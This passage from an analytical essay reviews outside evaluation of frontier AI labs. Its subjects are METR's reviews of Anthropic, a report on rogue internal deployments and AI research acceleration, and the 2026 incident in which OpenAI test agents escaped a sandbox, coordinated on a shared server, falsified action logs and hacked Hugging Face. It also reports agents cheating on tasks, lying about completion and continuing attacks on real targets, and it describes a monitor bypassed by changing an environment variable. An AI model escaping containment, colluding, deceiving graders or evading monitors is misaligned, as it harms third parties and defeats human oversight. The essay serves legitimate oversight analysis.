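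METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false and would say so, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would miss this 80% of the time, while ten such interviews would miss it about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

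METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims. It thought Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test, or act on a bad motive, without writing anything about it. METR also considered the hidden-objective experiment weak evidence that Anthropic could catch a misaligned model. The planted behaviour was broad and easy to trigger, so the experiment revealed little about subtler problems.

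Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR found them small and reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise one redacted passage about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models, which Anthropic did. Readers of an ordinary system card get no outside judgment of whether the missing material matters.

A later review was less favourable. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its original finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

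### Four companies and a one-month window

In both 2025 projects, METR examined particular models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026, instead covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. METR wanted a process it could repeat at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

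The project had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
2. Each company supplied non-public information, partly through a questionnaire, about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
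5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication.

The companies could comment on this draft but had no right to approve it, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. METR made minor edits in response. It said in its redaction statement that, apart from removals noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

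### Means, motive and opportunity

METR investigated whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They lacked the means to make it highly robust, so a company that investigated actively or made shutting it down a high priority would probably have stopped it.

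The three parts of this conclusion rest on different mixtures of evidence, which METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) outlines.

| | METR's own tests | Company answers | Public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended challenges | How staff used agents in their work | Reports of how AI performs in the real world |
| Motive | Cheating during METR's tasks | Incidents that companies reported privately | Incidents in system cards and similar reports |
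| Opportunity | Tests of models without written reasoning, and a METR researcher's three weeks inside Anthropic | Model architecture, training of the chain of thought, and monitoring | None among the main evidence METR lists |

According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the most capable models could complete almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. On projects where an agent could easily check its progress, such as rewriting a complex program without seeing the original code, agents could do work that would take an expert weeks. They were much worse at strategy and stealth. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it earned nothing in any of four runs.

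Most of the evidence on motive concerns cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, Opus was supposed to use GPT-3.5 to solve a problem, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noticed that the scoring covered only the output, so it used a free model it found online. 80,000 Hours considers the drive to finish a task the most likely reason for a rogue deployment, since an agent short of computing power might take more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 offers similar evidence, as the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for its predecessor.

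This motive is limited. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Cheating was most common on extremely difficult tasks, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

Opportunity depends more on the company than on the model. Agents often have the same permissions as the employee who runs them, and an outsider who tests a model through an API can't see what those permissions allow. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail.

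The confidential answers mattered most for METR's claim that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. METR's tests of models without written reasoning on four benchmarks gave this some support, but only someone who knows the architecture can confirm that it imposes such a limit. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's corrected answer in 2025 is a reason to treat that statement with some caution.

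### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In its next large project, METR studied whether AI was already speeding up AI development. A developer might use a model to build a stronger successor, then use that successor to build an even stronger model, so a large speed-up could leave little time to respond to new dangers.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw the company's figures on training methods, computing power and headcount, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

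METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

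The result depends on how METR did the calculation. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help (1 + 0.2 × 1). AI's share could be very different at two companies whose models have the same benchmark scores, because one might have bought more chips. An outside tester could measure how capable each model is but could not separate these causes without information about computing power, staff and the work that AI does inside each company.

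Outsiders also lack access to the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. But published disclosures had already come fairly close to METR's number. Mowshowitz notes that a recent Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR's access therefore helped more to explain the acceleration than to estimate its size.

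It also revealed a difference between what Anthropic believed and what it had published. In its August risk report, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it called a figure above 2 "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

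The public statement was true, but it hid how close the estimate was to the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, and list the important topics it could and couldn't discuss. That is better than an unexplained gap, but other researchers still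 can't check how METR interpreted the redacted evidence, much of which METR wrote had several plausible interpretations.

### The argument for auditing

The case for this kind of access predates METR's report. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency alone can't justify trust in the most advanced AI companies. Many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Published test results also rarely give enough detail for readers to judge whether findings apply outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad ones.

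Other industries routinely use auditors to solve this problem. A public company, for example, shows its accounts to a financial auditor, who keeps them confidential and publishes a conclusion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do the same for AI companies, with access to staff, internal models, training processes and records of decisions. Three of the 48 contributors worked at METR and others at AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in Google's double-blind test, so some contributors would probably do these audits themselves.

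They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify and how much the evaluator must still rely on the company's unverified claims. Charnock and colleagues' access levels instead describe what a company gives an evaluator.

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of early 2026. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for frontier AI.
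- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** would leave the auditor with still fewer assumptions to accept. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

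The Frontier Risk Report probably falls between the first two. METR assessed whole companies and used a good deal of confidential information, but it accepted many important answers without checking them independently.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. METR's report shows why, since the assessment window closed two months before publication and METR already expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

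### Consent and unverifiable answers

All four companies in the Frontier Risk Report took part voluntarily, and each could leave without explanation until it approved its information for publication. Listed companies, by contrast, can't decline a financial audit, which is part of why audits work. Readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. They also can't assume that the conclusions apply to developers outside the project, such as xAI or DeepSeek.

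METR acknowledged that its need for companies' cooperation affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A reader commented below METR's summary that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation.

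Money is less of a problem than access, which is harder to replace because only the company can supply it. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations but does accept free access and tokens, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results.

Companies have also kept different amounts of control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and includes contract excerpts that treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

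| METR's work | The company's control over publication | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Some details removed, with no effect on the conclusions |
| Sabotage report review, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it before publication | No changes |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies could remove their own non-public information, but not veto the report | Nothing else important removed, except where noted |
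| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

A company's formal power to redact is evidently a poor predictor of how much it will remove. Anthropic redacted nothing in October, when it had a veto, but redacted heavily in November under narrower rights. The difference is probably due to the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are more valuable to competitors than a critique of a risk report.

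METR's independence has not steadily increased. METR published the Frontier Risk Report without needing anyone's approval. A month later, in June 2026, OpenAI supplied updated answers to the same questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends confidential access. It argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should study it and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company said in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

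Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the Frontier Risk Report, sees a danger in relying on evaluators' judgment. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for auditing in the usual sense. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and researchers can't develop one if they never see the evidence.

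Cotra's objection is a good one, and METR's heavily redacted assessment six weeks later illustrates it. Confidential reviews can still be useful in the meantime. METR got Anthropic to correct an answer about its training, which readers of a public report could not have done. But companies could disclose more without revealing much to competitors. For example, they could publish their answers to the assurance checklist or commit in advance not to withdraw silently. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full acceleration report, which would let elected officials check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's methods.

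Answers that the evaluator cannot verify are a harder problem. For instance, METR couldn't directly confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into Opus 4. More interviews with staff before they know the company's official answer would help verify facts that many employees know. For facts that only a few people know, the evaluator would need access to the original records, or a law that penalises false answers.

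### Which failures METR found

METR was unusually good at finding wrong or selective claims. It prompted Anthropic to correct its answer about the chain of thought and showed that the company's private estimate of its acceleration was closer to 2 than its public wording suggested. It also identified gaps in Anthropic's evidence and recommended further tests, though the company had to be willing to run them.

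Access to internal models and their raw reasoning made METR less likely to miss a dangerous capability or behaviour that a model hides during tests. This access did not remove the second danger, as METR's criticism of the Opus 4 evidence shows. METR also relied on each company to identify its most capable model, and could not fully confirm that it had received the right one.

The Frontier Risk Report dealt directly with failures during internal deployment, which pre-release model testing mostly neglects. METR had warned in general terms about agents that overstep their limits before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The warning did not prevent the incident, which METR later helped investigate. METR also learned something about company practices, especially from the researcher who worked inside Anthropic, but it withheld some unflattering claims and avoided comparing companies.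 None of these projects covered harm to the public from everyday use.

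## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: a failure before release

Two months after METR published its Frontier Risk Report, OpenAI models under internal testing got out of their restricted environment and broke into the live systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a shared internal server. They found weaknesses in this server that let them reach the internet, and they used it to post messages to one another.

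OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on the server |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
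| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A new alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
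| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

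The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions using an open model on its own hardware. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

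In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full account on August 26. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the account is 37 pages long, and a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is 91 pages long.

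### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and had stopped using the unreleased research model by July 25. It then reduced network access across its research systems and moved risky code into stronger isolation. It also began extending automated monitoring of models' chains of thought to training and evaluations. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

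OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's fixes.

### What outsiders could have known

Some warning signs were public. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol had cheated, and METR had found that agents cheat most on extremely difficult tasks. In early July, a careful reader could have predicted that Sol would look for ways to cheat on a hard hacking test, but would have needed much more information to predict that it would help break into another company.

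OpenAI's published safeguards were harder to judge. The sandboxing described in its Frontier Governance Framework roughly matches the ExploitGym set-up, but the agents still escaped. An outsider could have discovered the weakness only by examining the package server or trying to escape through it.

Other information was missing altogether. Readers had no reason to expect a system card for an unreleased research model. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw on July 6, but the public did not learn about the earlier escapes until August.

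Outside tests did not fill the gap, because evaluators mostly worked through an API. According to Charnock and colleagues, the METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March attacked part of its internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. No outsider had done the same at OpenAI before July.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the incident, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spend six days at the company, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. They wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

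They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They tried to trace 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. At their request, OpenAI also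 let them interview nine of its researchers and gave them faster access to Sol for their analysis.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on Sol. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to collect information for the group. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway.

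ExploitGym contributed, because many of its tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

METR and OpenAI disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Agents had already found a way to generate the correct answers, but expected an automated grader to reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. If METR is right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

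The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on concealment. METR found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7% of its transcripts, all of them apparently small trials aimed at fooling the grader. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Both could be true if the monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, but neither report makes clear whether they do.

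### Limits of the investigation

The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI had also made off-limits to its own researchers. This meant they could not recreate a situation, change one detail and see whether the model still joined the attack. They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request whatever they needed.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did much of the reading. These agents ran on Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained some serious errors. One analysis overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart. Another described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them but were not confident that they would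 have noticed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators also admitted that while drafting the report they had considered the risk that it would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stood by their conclusions.

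The agreed scope was a bigger restriction. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company had handled its own investigation. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decision not to stop the test on June 27, and that account doesn't explain the staff's reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That seems a reasonable model for serious incidents, because the company under investigation would no longer choose the questions.

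### How the Anthropic and Meta incidents became public

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs. It began on July 23 and by the next day had found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the six runs affected three organisations and that the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. It informed the public on July 30.

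Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the tests on Claude. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left internet access on, although Claude was told in its prompt that it was off, so Claude did not have to break out of its environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

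Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour and named two alignment problems: reasoning that explained away evidence that the internet was real, and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Readers of only the first post would have had a more favourable impression.

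Meta's incident became public through a leak. On August 5, The Information published *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed the incident later that day. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Meta's statement did not name the model, which The Information had identified as Muse Spark 1.1 (SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026)). *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts. We don't know whether Meta would have disclosed the incident without the leak.

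One company's incident report can reveal problems at other companies. Some of Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months before OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to look. But a company can report only what it detects, and it controls the first description of what went wrong.

The event that triggers a report also matters. California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and a law that required reports only after serious harm would have produced no report before July 11. If companies had been required to report any escape from a test environment within California's usual 15 days, a report on the May 26 escape would have been due by June 10, a month before the break-in. This assumes that the staff who saw the escape recognised it as one.

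### Could testing the finished model have caught it?

Apollo Research argued in September that testing a model's final version could not have caught incidents like this one, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's work is evaluating models and it wants deeper access to them, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Apollo is right about the incident itself, because the research model had no public version to test and the agents did the damage during an evaluation. Testing OpenAI's finished products might even have been falsely reassuring, because OpenAI found that the system prompt and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

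The claim is too strong if it means that such tests cannot reveal the underlying tendency. METR had detected cheating in Sol, a finished model, and UK AISI's hacking tests exposed unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. OpenAI separately disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had also identified incidents in which its models exceeded a test's intended limits.

The tendency can be hard to find, though. In Anthropic's records, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. If runs were independent, an outsider who tried 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. But four of the six break-ins came from a single test whose fictional target shared its name with a real website, so the choice of test matters more than the number of runs.

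OpenAI later found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. An evaluator who compared checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, could have spotted the trend. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine such sensitive material and publish only their conclusions. But OpenAI already had these records and found the trend only after the break-in, so an outside evaluator would also have needed to know what to look for.

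### Would better disclosure have helped?

A longer description of OpenAI's safeguards would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could not have disclosed flaws it didn't know about, and describing its defences in detail would have helped attackers. Its staff had already seen agents escape and still let the tests continue.

A short statement of what OpenAI monitored could have been more useful. OpenAI acknowledges that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research work such as evaluations. Anthropic admits that its monitoring had also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Both companies could have disclosed this without helping attackers much, and outsiders might have asked why the most dangerous tests were supervised less than ordinary programming.

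OpenAI could also have published a rule that it would stop all similar tests after an escape until someone found the cause. Staff would then have had a clear reason to stop the run on June 27. Outsiders could have enforced the rule only if they had learned of the escape, so the rule would have worked best with a duty to report escapes.

### Which failures came to light

The case is the clearest example in this comparison of a failure during training or internal deployment. Neither published disclosures nor outside tests caught it in advance. Hugging Face discovered the harm, and the explanation came from OpenAI's internal records.

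Those records also showed poor company practice, such as the June 27 decision, and that OpenAI created a test of whether models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym only after the incident. The on-site investigators challenged OpenAI's account of the agents' motive, which suggests that outsiders can correct a mistaken or selective claim even under restrictive terms.

The investigators also found that agents working together reached milestones that one agent probably could not have reached alone, so an evaluator who tests one agent at a time could miss a dangerous capability. By reading the raw reasoning, the investigators found attempts to deceive the grader, but they could have missed more skilful tampering. The incident did not show whether OpenAI's released models match the versions it tests. Because it happened inside the company, it also provided no evidence about harm from customers'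 everyday use.

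## OpenAI's embedded assessors: working inside the company

METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI, but only after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more lasting arrangement, in which independent evaluators would work inside their companies with roughly the access that employees have. Researchers call this an embedded assessment. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where they can use its systems, question its staff and read its records.

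In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms give them much more than outside testers usually get, but less than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei made the first promise, committing Anthropic to hosting a review team with "ongoing access", according to a paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues for the research group GovAI. The team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on September 12 with a promise of "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, but neither company seems to have published terms since.

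By October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team similar access, and METR published its heavily redacted assessment of the company's research speed in November.

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a test was badly designed.

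### What evaluators can learn from inside

During a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March, for example, METR found a flaw that an outsider sending prompts through an API could not have found. Anthropic's monitoring covered only the agent traffic that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, altered the label and let the traffic bypass the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

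Evaluators inside a company can also investigate why a model's behaviour improves. When METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less often, because those models might have learned to evade the monitors. METR considered a traditional test before release unable to show whether they had.

Checkpoints would help evaluators see how a model's behavior changed during training. During one stage of training for o3, an older OpenAI model, the share of samples in which it mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. If such remarks became common in a new model and then vanished before its release, a tester with only the finished model would see nothing unusual. With the checkpoints, the tester could find out when the remarks disappeared and look for the cause in the training data from that period.

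A company's own tests can miss serious problems too. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it.

### Four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research describes its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes what OpenAI wrote about METR and Goodfire. In the table, a dash marks an unknown.

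| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine their developer's control, and would OpenAI notice? | Did a large training run produce misbehaviour that OpenAI missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | What do a model's internals reveal during training? |
| Staff | Six people | – | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
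| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Models and records | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Model internals |
| Employees | Pre-approved employees | – | No interviews among the listed terms | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
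| Payment | – | None, under METR's usual policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | – |
| Publication | Two reports, with possible redactions | – | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on itself or its successors.

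METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and developers reward it for success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's role is different because OpenAI expects its own researchers to be the main audience for Goodfire's findings and to use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work can be just as useful to OpenAI, but the public can't rely on it in the same way as an independent assessment.

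The pilots are much larger than the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three investigators from METR and Redwood. The four assessors seem to have published no findings from the pilots by early December, but Transluce was only due to start that month, and Apollo's work should continue until at least mid-March 2027.

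### Attestation, redaction and escalation

In METR's earlier work, attestations filled gaps in what the evaluators could check. In Apollo's pilot, they also affect what Apollo may publish, since it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could check the monitoring records for the gap and report it if it finds one. If it doesn't, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might refuse because the engineer was wrong, or because the engineer was right and the fact is embarrassing. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined to attest and explain how this limited its conclusions, though presumably without repeating what the engineer said.

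This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and Apollo from publishing a mistake. It also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore a warning.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. But Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

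Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. This restriction matters more than the redactions because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed the same tendency in another unreleased model, it could tell the company but not the public. Its public report could accurately describe good results for the released models and still give readers too favourable an impression.

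Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and provides independent oversight. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee's response would probably stay private, so outsiders might never know whether it had acted on a warning.

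### Objections to the terms

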